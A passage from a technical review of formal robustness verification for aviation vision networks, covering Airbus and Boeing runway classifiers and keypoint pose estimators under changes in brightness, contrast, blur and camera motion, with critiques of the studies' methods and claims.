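The percentages so far exclude the 197 test images that the network gets wrong without any change. Of all 1,342 test images, 80% are both classified correctly and proved robust for brightness at β = 0.1, and 63% for contrast at γ = 0.5. The network gets about one unaltered image in seven wrong, so better accuracy would help it more than further robustness to small brightness changes.

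Some errors are also more dangerous than others. A classifier that mistakes a vehicle for an aircraft still detects an obstacle on the taxiway, but one that labels a person "negative" misses the obstacle. The verified property counts both errors equally, and the published results are not broken down by class. An engineer could check for the more dangerous error separately by verifying only that the "person" score stays above the "negative" score for images of people. More of these images would probably pass because this condition is weaker.

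The small image size limits what the network can recognise, but the proofs still apply to the original crops. When an image is reduced by averaging, adding b to all 49 pixels in a block adds b to their average, and a contrast change carries over in the same way. A proof for the small image therefore covers the same change to the 224 × 224 crop, apart from rounding and clipping. Proofs about noise carry over too, because an average can't change by more than the pixel that changes most. However, some resizing methods give certain pixels negative weights and can amplify noise.

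A more serious limit is that the proofs cover only the classification of crops already centred on their object. On an aircraft, another program would first have to find the object in the full camera picture, and a change in light could make that program miss the object or crop it badly.

### Work since the Airbus study

Elboher and colleagues planned to verify larger Airbus networks with higher-resolution images, to vary brightness and contrast together, and to use the version of Marabou that produces checkable proofs. No results of this kind for an Airbus object classifier seem to have been published by autumn 2026.

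Some of the same Airbus researchers had already applied similar tests to a network that draws a box around a runway. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. It scores each predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A verifier first calculates how far each side of the predicted box can move under a given change to the image. The method then finds the lowest IoU that any box within these limits could have, and counts the prediction as stable if this is at least 0.5.

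This test is demanding for a distant runway. The smallest runway in the images covers 70 pixels, for example a 7 × 10 box. If each side of the box can move by one pixel, the box shrinks to 5 × 8 in the worst case, which gives an IoU of 40/70, or 0.57. If each side can move by two pixels, the worst-case IoU drops to 0.26 and the proof fails. The permitted changes were correspondingly small, with brightness shifts of at most 0.02 and noise of at most 0.002, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 for the object classifier.

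In the Airbus study, Marabou started every query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) speeds up repeated queries by having Marabou record combinations of ReLU states that it has already ruled out. A combination that is impossible for a set of images is also impossible for any subset of it, so the record remains valid when the range shrinks but not when it grows. In the contrast search, a query at γ = 0.2 could reuse the record from 0.5, but a query at 0.7 could not. The method made verification up to 1.9 times faster, which is useful but wouldn't by itself make it feasible to verify much larger networks.

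The Airbus and Hebrew University groups have turned to formal explanations, which identify a small set of pixels that guarantees the network's output whatever values the other pixels take. *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, 2025) presents their joint work, and *FAME* (2026) continues it. Airbus also develops its own verification software. A training session published by ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, introduces decomon, a tool for bound propagation, and Keras2Marabou, which connects networks built with the Keras library to Marabou.

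Image size remains an obstacle to verification. In 2026, Durand and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether a runway is visible, and they too reduced every picture to 32 × 32 pixels so that current verifiers could handle it. They counted a runway as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and as absent if it covered less than one. They left out everything in between, which excluded the distant runways that a landing system would have to find first.

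## How robust are the tested networks that locate an aircraft from keypoints?

Researchers have verified two keypoint systems against changes in brightness and contrast. One is Boeing's landing network, and the other, from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, locates a parked aircraft. Unlike a classifier's output, which is either right or wrong, a keypoint can be off by one pixel or fifty. The effect of that error is clear only after Perspective-n-Point (PnP) has computed a position from the keypoints.

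### From heatmap to position

Boeing's system reduces each 4000 × 3096 pixel picture to 112 × 112 pixels in greyscale, so each remaining pixel covers a block of about 36 × 28 original ones. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the early layers to the late ones. Its 16 heatmaps cover the four runway corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The system takes the pixel with the highest value in each heatmap as the keypoint.

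PnP then looks for the camera position and orientation that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{16} \big\| v_k - \mathrm{proj}(p_k) \big\|^2$$

where v_k is the pixel position of keypoint k, p_k is its known position in the world, and proj(p_k) is the pixel where it would appear from the candidate pose. Because the errors are squared, one keypoint that is 16 pixels off counts as much as 256 keypoints that are one pixel off.

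Suppose that only the aircraft's sideways position is unknown, that all keypoints are about equally far away, and that a runway 45 m wide spans 20 pixels. One pixel then corresponds to 2.25 m, and the best fit is the average of the keypoint shifts. If one of 16 keypoints shifts 16 pixels sideways, the average moves by one pixel, or 2.25 m. With only the four corners, it would move by four pixels, or 9 m.

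Distance can be even more sensitive. The same runway's distance in metres is 20,000 divided by its width in pixels, so at 1,000 m it is 20 pixels wide. Measuring 21 pixels instead gives 952 m, which is 48 m too close. Valentin and colleagues add that the calculation becomes sensitive to small keypoint errors at low altitude.

PnP can also hide keypoint errors. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a linear approximation of PnP. Any part of a keypoint error that looks like a camera movement shifts the estimated pose, and only the rest appears as a mismatch between the detected and fitted points. Four corners supply eight coordinates for six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two for checking the fit. Sixteen keypoints leave 26, so a single wrong keypoint shifts the pose less and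 is easier to detect.

Choosing the highest pixel in a heatmap as the keypoint can make the keypoint jump suddenly when the light changes. Suppose a heatmap has a value of 5.0 at column 30, 4.9 at column 50 and very low values elsewhere. A change of light that adds 0.2 to the second peak moves the keypoint by 20 columns. Valentin and colleagues instead average all pixel positions, with weights that grow exponentially with the heatmap values. Their method would move the keypoint only from column 39.5 to column 40.5, but both positions lie between the two peaks and are probably wrong. The exponential weights are also harder for a verifier to handle than a search for the highest pixel.

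### Boeing's landing network

The U-Net has about 1.6 million non-linear elements, compared with roughly 8,000 ReLUs in the Airbus classifier. Kouvaros and colleagues tested it on 20 randomly chosen images and required that no keypoint move by even one pixel. A query that reached the three-hour limit counts as undecided.

| Change | Range | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
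| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The contrast ranges make sense only as deviations from a factor of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the two smaller brightness ranges and the smallest contrast range change a pixel by less than one 8-bit grey level, so the proofs for them have little practical value. The results for ±0.05 are more useful because that range allows brightness shifts of up to 12 whole grey levels. The network withstood this on 16 of the 20 images. With so few images, the true share could plausibly be between 56% and 94%.

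Kouvaros and colleagues chose ranges in which the results change from proofs to counterexamples, so the ranges don't represent the light a landing aircraft would meet. They also report that the network withstands larger changes in contrast than in brightness, but the evidence is weak, because at ±0.05 the results differ by only two images. The contrast and brightness ranges also aren't equivalent, because a 5% gain changes a pixel of 0.4 by only 0.02, while the brightness shift changes every pixel by up to 0.05.

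It is remarkable that two images failed within a brightness range of ±0.0005, an eighth of a grey level. The likely cause is a near tie between two pixels in a heatmap. In such a small image, a runway corner often lies close to the border between two pixels, which then have almost the same value. Suppose that a change of light can move each peak by up to 0.01 pixels either way, and that the peaks are evenly spread within their pixels. Each coordinate then has a 2% chance of crossing a border. With 32 coordinates, the chance that at least one keypoint moves is

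$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$$

Almost half of the images would therefore break the exact condition, although no peak had moved by more than a hundredth of a pixel.

Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is "likely to introduce errors in the PnP estimation during deployment". However, they did not calculate any positions, so it is unclear how far their counterexamples would shift the aircraft's estimated position. Even a one-pixel error could be harmful, because each pixel covers a large block of the original picture.

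With the exact condition, the proof covers the whole pipeline without any analysis of PnP, because if no keypoint moves, PnP receives the same input and calculates the same position. But the proof only shows that the position stays the same, not that it is correct, because the comparison is with the network's own output on the unaltered image.

The study also tested noise in small areas around the keypoints, to represent a runway that is only partly hard to see. With noise of 0.01, the network was robust on all the images when the areas were of size 2 and on none when they were of size 64. Some improvement is inevitable when fewer pixels can change, but the result suggests that the network uses a wide area to place each keypoint. If so, a change of light far from a runway corner could still move its keypoint.

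### Tolerances in degrees and metres

A more useful condition would allow keypoints to move as long as the calculated position stays accurate enough. But checking every combination of keypoint movements is impossible. If each of 16 keypoints could stay in place or move to one of the eight neighbouring pixels, there would be 9^16, or almost two million billion, combinations to run through PnP.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, avoided this problem for a different task. Their system calculates where a parked airliner is relative to a camera looking down at it, using 23 keypoints spread over the aircraft's surface. The network they tested against changes in light has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and takes colour images of 64 × 64 pixels.

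The basic tolerance is 10 degrees for each of three angles, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third, presumably the distance from the camera. A factor α scales all of these limits, so at α = 0.1 they are 1 degree, 0.4 m and 2 m.

The first step converts these limits into limits on the keypoints. Close to the correct pose, small keypoint errors have an almost linear effect:

$$\delta\xi \approx M\,\delta v$$

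Here δv lists the 46 coordinate errors of the 23 keypoints, δξ lists the six errors in position and orientation, and the matrix M gives how strongly each coordinate affects each part of the pose. A limit on any pose error thus becomes a limit on a weighted sum of keypoint errors.

The available verifiers couldn't check a condition that links several keypoints. Luo and colleagues therefore gave each keypoint its own rectangle of permitted positions. They made the rectangles as large as possible while still satisfying

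$$\sum_{j=1}^{46} |M_{ij}|\,\delta v_j \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for each } i$$

where δv_j is now the largest permitted error in coordinate j and ε_i is the limit on part i of the pose. The absolute values mean that the limits hold even if every keypoint is wrong by the maximum amount in the most harmful direction.

The second step turns this into a classification problem. Luo and colleagues divide each heatmap into patches the size of the keypoint's rectangle, with one centred on the correct position, and replace each patch with its average. The verifier then has to prove that the correct patch keeps the highest average, as it would prove that the correct class keeps the highest score.

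This replacement is valid only if each heatmap has a single symmetrical peak. Suppose the correct patch contains the values 5, 5 and 5, and a wrong patch contains 0, 9 and 0. The averages are 5 and 3, so the verifier would report that the keypoint is in the right place, even though the highest pixel is the 9 in the wrong patch. Luo and colleagues checked heatmaps from 3,000 unaltered images and 4,000 images with added objects, and found them largely symmetrical. But those heatmaps came from a larger network, and the changes did not include brightness or contrast. The check also doesn't rule out an irregular heatmap somewhere in the permitted set, as a proof must.

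### Joint tolerances

Separate rectangles exclude acceptable combinations of keypoint positions because errors in different keypoints can cancel each other out. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with two keypoints on an image of 3 × 3 pixels, one in the centre and one in the top left corner. The pose is acceptable if the sum of their four coordinate errors lies between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible combinations of positions, 30 meet this condition. The separate rectangles in the example permit only three of them, in which the first keypoint stays in place or moves one pixel left or right and the second does not move.

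Luo and Liu therefore check the weighted sums directly. They first calculate bounds on all the heatmaps that the network can produce for the permitted images. They then ask a mixed-integer optimiser to find a set of heatmaps within these bounds that meets two conditions:

- the chosen keypoints together break at least one of the limits on the weighted sums;
- in each heatmap, the value at the chosen keypoint is at least as high as the value at every position that could be part of an acceptable combination.

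A yes-or-no variable for each heatmap pixel marks whether that pixel is chosen as the keypoint. If the optimiser shows that no solution exists, the keypoints are robust. The method uses the highest pixel itself, so it doesn't need patches or assume that peaks are symmetrical.

Twenty-three heatmaps of 64 × 64 pixels need 94,208 yes-or-no variables, but most pixels can never have the highest value and can be left out. In tests with four objects placed beside the aircraft, leaving them out reduced the number of variables to about 50 on average. When the objects covered part of the aircraft, many more pixels could have the highest value, and the average rose to between 800 and 2,000.

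The table shows the results for the largest changes of light, which were gain changes of up to 1% either way and brightness shifts of up to two grey levels out of 255. "Images" is the number of images on which the keypoints met the tolerance before any change. An image passed the random test if the network also met the tolerance on 100 random images from the permitted set.

| Change | Tolerance factor α | Images | Passed random test | Proved, joint | Proved, separate |
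|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast ±1% | 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 199 | 108 |
| | 0.5 | 198 | 198 | 198 | 0 |
| | 0.2 | 190 | 187 | 123 | 0 |
| | 0.1 | 97 | 82 | 8 | 0 |
| Brightness ±2/255 | 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 198 | 109 |
| | 0.5 | 198 | 198 | 198 | 0 |
| | 0.2 | 190 | 190 | 121 | 0 |
| | 0.1 | 97 | 86 | 7 | 0 |

The joint method is clearly better. At α = 0.5, which allows errors of 5 degrees, 2 m and 10 m, it proved every image robust, while the separate method proved none. Changes in light contributed little to the separate method's failure, since it also proved none at this tolerance when contrast varied by only ±0.05%, an eighth of a grey level for a white pixel. The rectangles were probably smaller than the errors the network makes on unaltered images, so most proofs were impossible even with no change in light.

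Accuracy becomes the main problem at the strictest tolerance, α = 0.1, where the network's predictions were acceptable for only 97 of the 200 images before any change in lighting. The joint method proved robustness for seven or eight of these, although more than 80 passed the random test. The network may still be robust on the unproved images, because the calculated bounds include heatmaps that it can't produce.

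Luo and Liu attribute the gap between proofs and tests to these loose bounds. This explanation may be incomplete, because the gap remains even for very small contrast changes, where the bounds should be fairly tight. With changes of only ±0.05% and α = 0.2, all 190 images passed the random test, but the method proved only 143 of them robust. Near ties between heatmap pixels could explain some of the missing proofs, since even slightly loose bounds cannot rule out that the keypoint moves when two pixels are nearly tied.

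Verification was reasonably fast. At α = 1, the joint method averaged 33 seconds per image for brightness shifts of one grey level and 66 seconds for two, while the separate method averaged 29 and 58 seconds. One entry in the contrast results, 123.3 seconds for the separate method, is probably a misprint for 23.3, since wider contrast ranges took less than half as long at the same tolerance.

The small range of lighting changes tested is a bigger limitation than the speed. Luo and Liu call the changes moderate, but few people would notice a shift of two grey levels or a gain of 1%. The Boeing landing study tested up to about 13 levels, and the Airbus classifier study up to 127. The high success rates for the parked aircraft therefore don't show that its network is more robust than the other two.

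### Does a keypoint tolerance guarantee the position?

Luo and Liu's proofs cover only the keypoints. They carry over to the aircraft's position if the linear formula is accurate, but PnP isn't linear, and the formula works better for strict tolerances than for loose ones. In the runway example, the distance is 20,000 divided by the width w. Near w = 20, each pixel changes the distance by about 50 m, so the linear formula allows an error of four pixels for a tolerance of 200 m. But at a width of 16 pixels, the calculated distance is 1,250 m, which is 250 m too far. The exact limit is an error of 3.33 pixels, or a width of 16.67. For a tolerance of 50 m, the linear formula allows an error of one pixel, and the true distance error is then at most 53 m.

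Luo and colleagues tested this step 5,000 times for each of 3,000 images, each time moving all 23 keypoints to the edges of their rectangles in random directions and running PnP. The table gives the share of trials in which the pose stayed within its limits. The safety factor divides the permitted keypoint errors to compensate for the linear formula.

| Safety factor | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.0 |
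|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 99.90% | 99.66% | 98.83% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 99.9993% | 99.989% | 99.989% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9999% |

At α = 1 without a safety factor, about 15,000 of the 15 million trials exceeded the tolerance. The linear step is therefore unsound, because a verifier can correctly prove that every keypoint stays in its rectangle and the position can still be too far off. Even if every trial had stayed within the tolerance, that wouldn't be a proof, because 46 coordinates give each set of rectangles about 70 trillion corners and the test covered 5,000 per image.

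Luo and colleagues say a successful verification shows robustness "with high probability". That probability applies to random keypoint errors, but a change of light can push many keypoints in the same direction. A larger safety factor reduces the risk, but far fewer images can then be proved robust. For brightness shifts of one grey level at α = 1, raising the factor from 1 to 1.5 reduced the share of images proved robust from 57% to 15%.

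The joint method depends on the linear formula even more. Its limits apply only to weighted sums, so it can accept one keypoint that is far too high and another that is far too low if their calculated effects cancel. The linear formula is least reliable for errors this large. The sampling test doesn't cover such combinations, because Luo and Liu ran it only for the separate rectangles and not for the joint limits. A simple first check would be to sample keypoints from the joint set, run PnP on them and count how often the pose exceeds its tolerance.

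A sound proof would need a different way to get from keypoints to the pose. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, keep every pose from which all the keypoints would appear inside their permitted areas, using the actual camera geometry instead of a linear formula. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) develops the idea for square areas, which are easier to compute with than round ones and similar to the rectangles Luo and colleagues use.

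In both methods, the areas come from statistics on earlier predictions, so they contain the true keypoints only with a stated probability. A verifier could instead prove that each predicted keypoint stays within a certain distance of its true position for every permitted image. The true pose would then always lie in the set of poses consistent with those limits. An engineer would still have to calculate how far PnP's answer could be from the other poses in that set.

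Theau and Ducoffe don't need a linear formula in their search for failures, because each trial runs the actual PnP calculation.

### Does the input set contain every change of light?

Both studies of the parked aircraft describe the permitted images as a convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of some example images. For brightness, the examples are the original image, a copy brighter by β and a copy darker by β. For contrast, they are the original, a copy with higher gain and a copy with lower gain.

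The method is flexible because the examples can come from any source. An engineer could take a picture with and without a shadow, and the averages would cover every depth of shadow between the two. Averages suit solid objects less well, because if one picture contains a person and the other doesn't, the pictures in between show a half-transparent person.

Luo and colleagues clip the brighter and darker copies of an image to the valid range before averaging them, so the resulting convex hull can leave out real images. Their claim that the hull "perfectly captures the entire range of brightness or contrast shifts" is true as long as no pixel reaches black or white.

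Take two pixels, 0.6 and 0.9, and brightness shifts of up to 0.4. The three example images are

$$(0.6,\,0.9), \qquad (1.0,\,1.0), \qquad (0.2,\,0.5)$$

A shift of 0.1 gives the image (0.7, 1.0). No weighted average of the three examples can produce it, because the second pixel is fully white only in the brightest example, where the first pixel is white too. In the convex hull, the second pixel can be at most 0.925 when the first is 0.7.

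The gap can lead to a false proof. Suppose a network is correct whenever the margin

$$m = 0.79 + 0.25\,x_1 - x_2$$

is positive. The margins for the three examples are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.34. Since the formula is linear, no average of the examples can have a margin below 0.04, and a verifier would rightly prove robustness over the convex hull. But the real image (0.7, 1.0) has a margin of −0.035, so the network fails on it.

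For brightness, the missing value can differ from the nearest one in the convex hull by up to β/4, which happens when a pixel reaches white halfway through the range. With β = 0.4, the difference can be 0.1, or about 25 grey levels.

The problem hardly affects the experiments because their ranges are so small. With shifts of up to one grey level, the three examples are the only possible 8-bit images, so none are missing. With shifts of up to two levels, the largest difference is half a grey level, and it occurs only for pixels one level away from black or white. The 1% contrast range also leaves a gap of less than one level. The problem would become serious if someone used the same method for the much larger changes that occur outdoors.

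An engineer can easily fix this by adding an example image for every shift at which some pixel reaches black or white. As the brightness rises, each pixel's value increases linearly until it reaches white and then stays there, so the convex hull will then contain every brightness change. Adding many examples makes the set larger and the proof harder, so for wide ranges the ReLU clipping layer described earlier is probably better.

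Neither is necessary for the brightness ranges in these experiments, because shifts of up to two whole grey levels produce only five different 8-bit images, including the original. Running the network and PnP on all five would give the errors directly in degrees and metres.

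## How do geometric changes differ, and can they be combined with changes of light?

A brightness or contrast change alters each pixel in place. When the camera turns or moves, the image content shifts to other pixels, and a pixel's value no longer changes linearly with the angle or distance. The single added layer that describes a change of light exactly therefore doesn't work for camera movements, so a verifier has to rely on limits on each pixel's value.

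### Why a moving image is harder to describe

To rotate an image, a program works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it calculates which point of the original lands there. With positions measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (i, j) takes its value from the point

$$u = i\cos\theta + j\sin\theta, \qquad v = -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle of rotation. This point usually lies between pixels, so the program mixes the four nearest ones and gives more weight to those that are closer (bilinear interpolation):

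$$p(\theta) = \sum_{k,l} x_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-l|)$$

The original pixel values are constants, but θ appears inside sines, cosines, absolute values and a product.

A simple sideways movement already shows the problem. Suppose a painted marking one pixel wide, with a brightness of 0.8, slides across asphalt with a brightness of 0.3. After the image has moved t pixels, a pixel that started just beside the marking has the value

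$$g(t) = 0.3 + 0.5\,\max(0,\,1-|t-1|)$$

It rises to 0.8 at t = 1 and returns to 0.3 at t = 2. No straight line in t can match this, but three ReLUs can, so this case still has an exact encoding. A finite number of ReLUs can't exactly match diagonal movement, which multiplies two such functions, or rotation, which adds sines and cosines.

Mohapatra and colleagues approximate each of these operations in its own layer. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified geometric robustness* that the resulting limits are loose because each operation adds its own error.

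### Bounding one pixel in three steps

A more precise approach treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function and encloses it between two straight lines. The tool DeepG does this in three steps, which the marking example illustrates for the upper line with t between 0 and 2.

The first step samples the pixel's value at t = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, which gives 0.3, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.3. The horizontal line at 0.55 has the smallest average gap of any line that stays on or above all four samples. It isn't yet a valid upper limit, because the true value at t = 1 is 0.8.

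The second step calculates a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change. Here the constant is 0.5 per pixel of movement.

The third step uses this constant to correct the line. It divides the range into pieces, takes the value in the middle of each piece and adds the most it could rise before the end of the piece. With four pieces, the highest middle value is 0.675 and the possible rise is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The pixel therefore never exceeds 0.8, and moving the line up by 0.25 makes it sound. Three pieces would give 0.97, which is also sound but looser.

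A 32 × 32 greyscale image needs 2,048 such lines, one above and one below each pixel. The verifier then checks every image whose pixels stay between their lines. These include images that no rotation produces, and any counterexample among those is spurious.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces each line with several. In the example, the lines 0.3 + 0.5t and 1.3 − 0.5t together follow the rise and fall exactly, which halves the area between the upper and lower limits. More lines wouldn't reduce it further, because the region between the limits has to be convex and so always includes the space under the peak.

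On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, this raised the share of images proved robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees from 20% to 48%, and the share proved robust to translation from zero to 32%. The tests covered 50 digits and passed each range to the verifier without splitting it.

Cohen and Ducoffe's group kept the straight lines and cut the range more finely. Their tool, Super-DeepG, processes all pixels and pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, cut into 6-degree pieces, it verified 86 of 100 digits, compared with 91 for the piecewise method. With 1-degree pieces it verified 98, every digit the network had classified correctly.

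Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per digit, and DeepG took 211 seconds for the same result. Part of this 526-fold speedup comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. In a test on 100 small colour photographs, the network classified 74 correctly, and both tools proved it robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees on 65 of those. Cohen and colleagues developed Super-DeepG with runway detection in mind, but so far it covers only classifiers.

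### From camera motion to pixels

A real camera can move in six ways. It can roll, pitch and yaw, and it can move forwards, sideways and vertically. Durand and colleagues link these movements to pixel values through a homography, the mapping between two views of the same flat surface:

$$H = K\Big(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K^{-1}$$

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its change of position. The vector n is perpendicular to the ground, and d is the camera's distance from the ground. The inverse of H turns a pixel's position in the new image into three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the pixel takes its value from the point (h₁/h₃, h₂/h₃) in the original image.

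The division produces perspective. For a yaw of ψ, with horizontal positions measured from the centre and a focal length of f pixels, the source position is

$$u_0 = f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + u\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - u\sin\psi}$$

A camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view and an image 1,024 pixels wide has a focal length of about 887 pixels. One degree of yaw shifts the content by 15 pixels at the centre of the image and by 21 at the right-hand edge.

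Because of the division, the formula is also undefined where the denominator is zero, and no Lipschitz constant exists there. For yaw, Durand and colleagues found that this happens only beyond 72 degrees, far outside the ranges they tested. They could therefore calculate the steepest possible slope for each movement, fit piecewise-linear limits as Batten and colleagues do, and pass them to Venus.

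This model suits a runway because the surface is flat, but not trees, hangars or parked aircraft, which shift against the ground when the camera changes position. If the camera only rotates, the formula holds for any scene.

The first networks tested came from the VNN-COMP benchmarks. The table gives the share of 100 images proved robust when one movement at a time varied from zero up to 5 degrees or 1 m.

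| Movement | Effect on the image | Digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | Plain rotation | 61% | 69% |
| Pitch | Perspective change | 5% | 10% |
| Yaw | Perspective change | 25% | 7% |
| Forwards | Similar to a zoom, but not identical | 50% | 21% |
| Sideways | Shear | 73% | 83% |
| Vertical | Vertical stretch | 53% | 24% |

The networks were most robust to roll and sideways movement, which involve no perspective. The angles are easier to interpret than the distances, since a handwritten digit has no real distance from the camera. For traffic signs, the verifier did not prove any image robust to any of the six movements, although 178 of those queries timed out.

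The share of digits proved robust to yaw fell as the range of yaw widened, from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. The results also depended on how the program filled the empty border that appears when the image moves. At a yaw of 2.5 degrees, 34% of the small photographs were robust with black borders and 42% with mirrored ones.

### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues then tested their runway visibility classifier and proved it robust to translations of 10 cm on only 16% of the test images, and to rotations of 1 degree on only 1%. An airliner approaching at 70 m/s travels 10 cm in 1.4 milliseconds, so even the 16% result covers far less movement than occurs between two video frames.

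The low shares don't establish that the network fails on the remaining images. From 100 m above the ground, a level camera that moves 10 cm sideways shifts the bottom row of the classifier's 32 × 32 image by

$$\frac{0.1}{100} \times 16 = 0.016 \text{ pixels}$$

This changes a pixel by at most 0.016, and only where black meets white. In the benchmark tests, the search that corrects the limits had a tolerance of 0.01, so each limit could lie up to 0.01 further out than necessary. If the runway test used the same tolerance and similar heights, the looseness was about as large as the effect under study. Durand and colleagues trained the classifier without any robustness objective, so it may well be fragile, but we can't distinguish fragility from loose limits using the published figures.

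Durand and colleagues measured the reported gains of "up to 89% speedup and 7% tighter bounds" on plain image rotations, not camera motion, because the earlier piecewise method can't handle perspective. The two gains also come from different tests. For small photographs and rotations of 5 degrees, the time to calculate the limits fell by 89%, from 910 to 99 seconds per image, but the limits were only 1% tighter. At 20 degrees, the limits were 7% tighter and the time fell by 40%.

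### A search for failures in pose estimation

The August 2026 study by Theau and Ducoffe tests a landing system against camera roll and contrast but doesn't prove robustness. It uses GeoRobust, a search tool introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023). GeoRobust builds on the DIRECT algorithm, which divides the range of angles into pieces, runs the system at the centre of each and subdivides the pieces that look most promising.

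By changing roll alone, the search could push the error above the 1,000 m limit on at least 90% of the images. This required allowing about 15 degrees of roll within about 2,600 m of the runway, and about 30 degrees at medium and long range.

Theau and Ducoffe call the cases where the search found too few failures within 45 degrees a zone of "guaranteed robustness", but the search can miss a failure between the angles it tried. They also report that ten rounds cut the area that could contain the worst case by over 80%, which is too strong a claim for standard DIRECT. If two pieces of equal size have errors of 500 m and 400 m at their centres, DIRECT treats only the first as promising, although the second may contain an error of 2,000 m. The algorithm can return to the second piece later, so it approaches the worst case if it runs long enough, but ten rounds are not enough to show that the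 other pieces are safe.

The convergence argument also assumes that the position error changes gradually with the angle. This assumption fails when the network no longer detects the runway, because the recorded error then jumps to 5,000 m. The failures the search found are still real. Theau and Ducoffe plan to add formal verifiers to the search.

### Blur

Blur also mixes neighbouring pixels, but it is much easier to encode than rotation because the positions don't move. Brückner and Lomuscio let a strength z run from 0 (the original image) to 1 (a fully blurred one):

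$$x'_i = x_i + z\,(k_i - x_i)$$

Here k_i is the pixel's value in the fully blurred image. As with contrast, one added layer with z as its only input represents the blur exactly for a fixed image. Other values of k_i produce camera shake or sharpening.

One study verified a network with 11.7 million parameters on 50 small photographs, and the verifier reached a definite answer for every query. At every strength up to the maximum, 32 images were robust to a blur over 3 × 3 pixels, but only 10 were robust to one over 9 × 9 pixels. With sharpening over 9 × 9 pixels, 40 were robust. An older method that allows every possible blur of a given size proved none of the images robust.

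For camera shake, the formula at half strength blends a sharp image with a smeared one, whereas a real shake of half the length produces a shorter smear. An engineer would therefore need a separate query for each length of shake.

The table compares the encodings for one 32 × 32 greyscale image before any clipping to black or white.

| Change | Parameters | Linear for a fixed image? |
|---|---|---|
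| Noise | 1,024 | Yes |
| Brightness | 1 | Yes |
| Contrast | 1 | Yes |
| Bias field, third order | 16 | Yes |
| Blur of one shape | 1 | Yes |
| Camera motion | Up to 6 | No |

### Contrast with noise

Combining two linear changes can produce a product of two parameters. Whether it does depends on the order. For contrast and noise, where n_i is the noise on pixel i, the two possibilities are

$$\text{noise after contrast:}\quad x'_i = \mu + c\,(x_i-\mu) + n_i$$

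$$\text{noise before contrast:}\quad x'_i = \mu + c\,(x_i+n_i-\mu) = \mu + c\,(x_i-\mu) + c\,n_i$$

The first line is linear in c and n_i for a fixed image, but the second contains the product c·n_i. Elboher and colleagues write that for contrast there is "no immediate way to encode a simultaneous noise perturbation". This applies only when the noise is added before the contrast change. If the noise is added afterward, their contrast layer needs just one extra input per pixel, with a weight of 1.

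Even noise that comes first has an exact encoding. As with brightness, the product can become a new input, n*_i, with the limits

$$-\varepsilon c \le n^*_i \le \varepsilon c$$

A tool that accepts only separate intervals can instead allow noise of up to ε(1 + γ) after the contrast change, which covers every case. The same substitution works for contrast and blur, where the product is cz.

In practice, noise can arise before or after a change in contrast. Haze reduces contrast before the light reaches the sensor, so the sensor's noise comes afterwards, whereas electronic gain amplifies noise that is already there. The greater obstacle is that the number of inputs rises from 1 to 1,025, and noise alone left many of the Airbus queries undecided.

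### Light and motion together

An engineer who has one proof for contrast and another for motion can't conclude that the network withstands both at once. Take three neighbouring pixels, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and a network that is correct when x₁ − x₂ is greater than 0.1. If the contrast factor is c and the image moves left by a fraction t of a pixel, the margin is

$$m = 0.2\,c\,(1-t) - 0.1$$

With t = 0, the lowest margin for any c between 0.6 and 1.4 is 0.02. With c = 1, the lowest margin for any t up to 0.4 is also 0.02. But at c = 0.6 and t = 0.4 together, the margin is −0.028 and the network fails. On a graph of c against t, the separate proofs cover only two lines within the rectangle that the joint property covers.

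Contrast is harder than brightness to add to a geometric encoding because it multiplies a term that depends on the movement, as in c(1 − t). A verifier can handle brightness by adding b to the limits it already has for each moving pixel. For contrast, it has to fit limits over both parameters at once, using a plane instead of each line and a Lipschitz constant for each direction. Batten and colleagues include both gain and brightness in their formula for a moving pixel, so their method can in principle combine these changes with movement, but their main results vary only the geometry.

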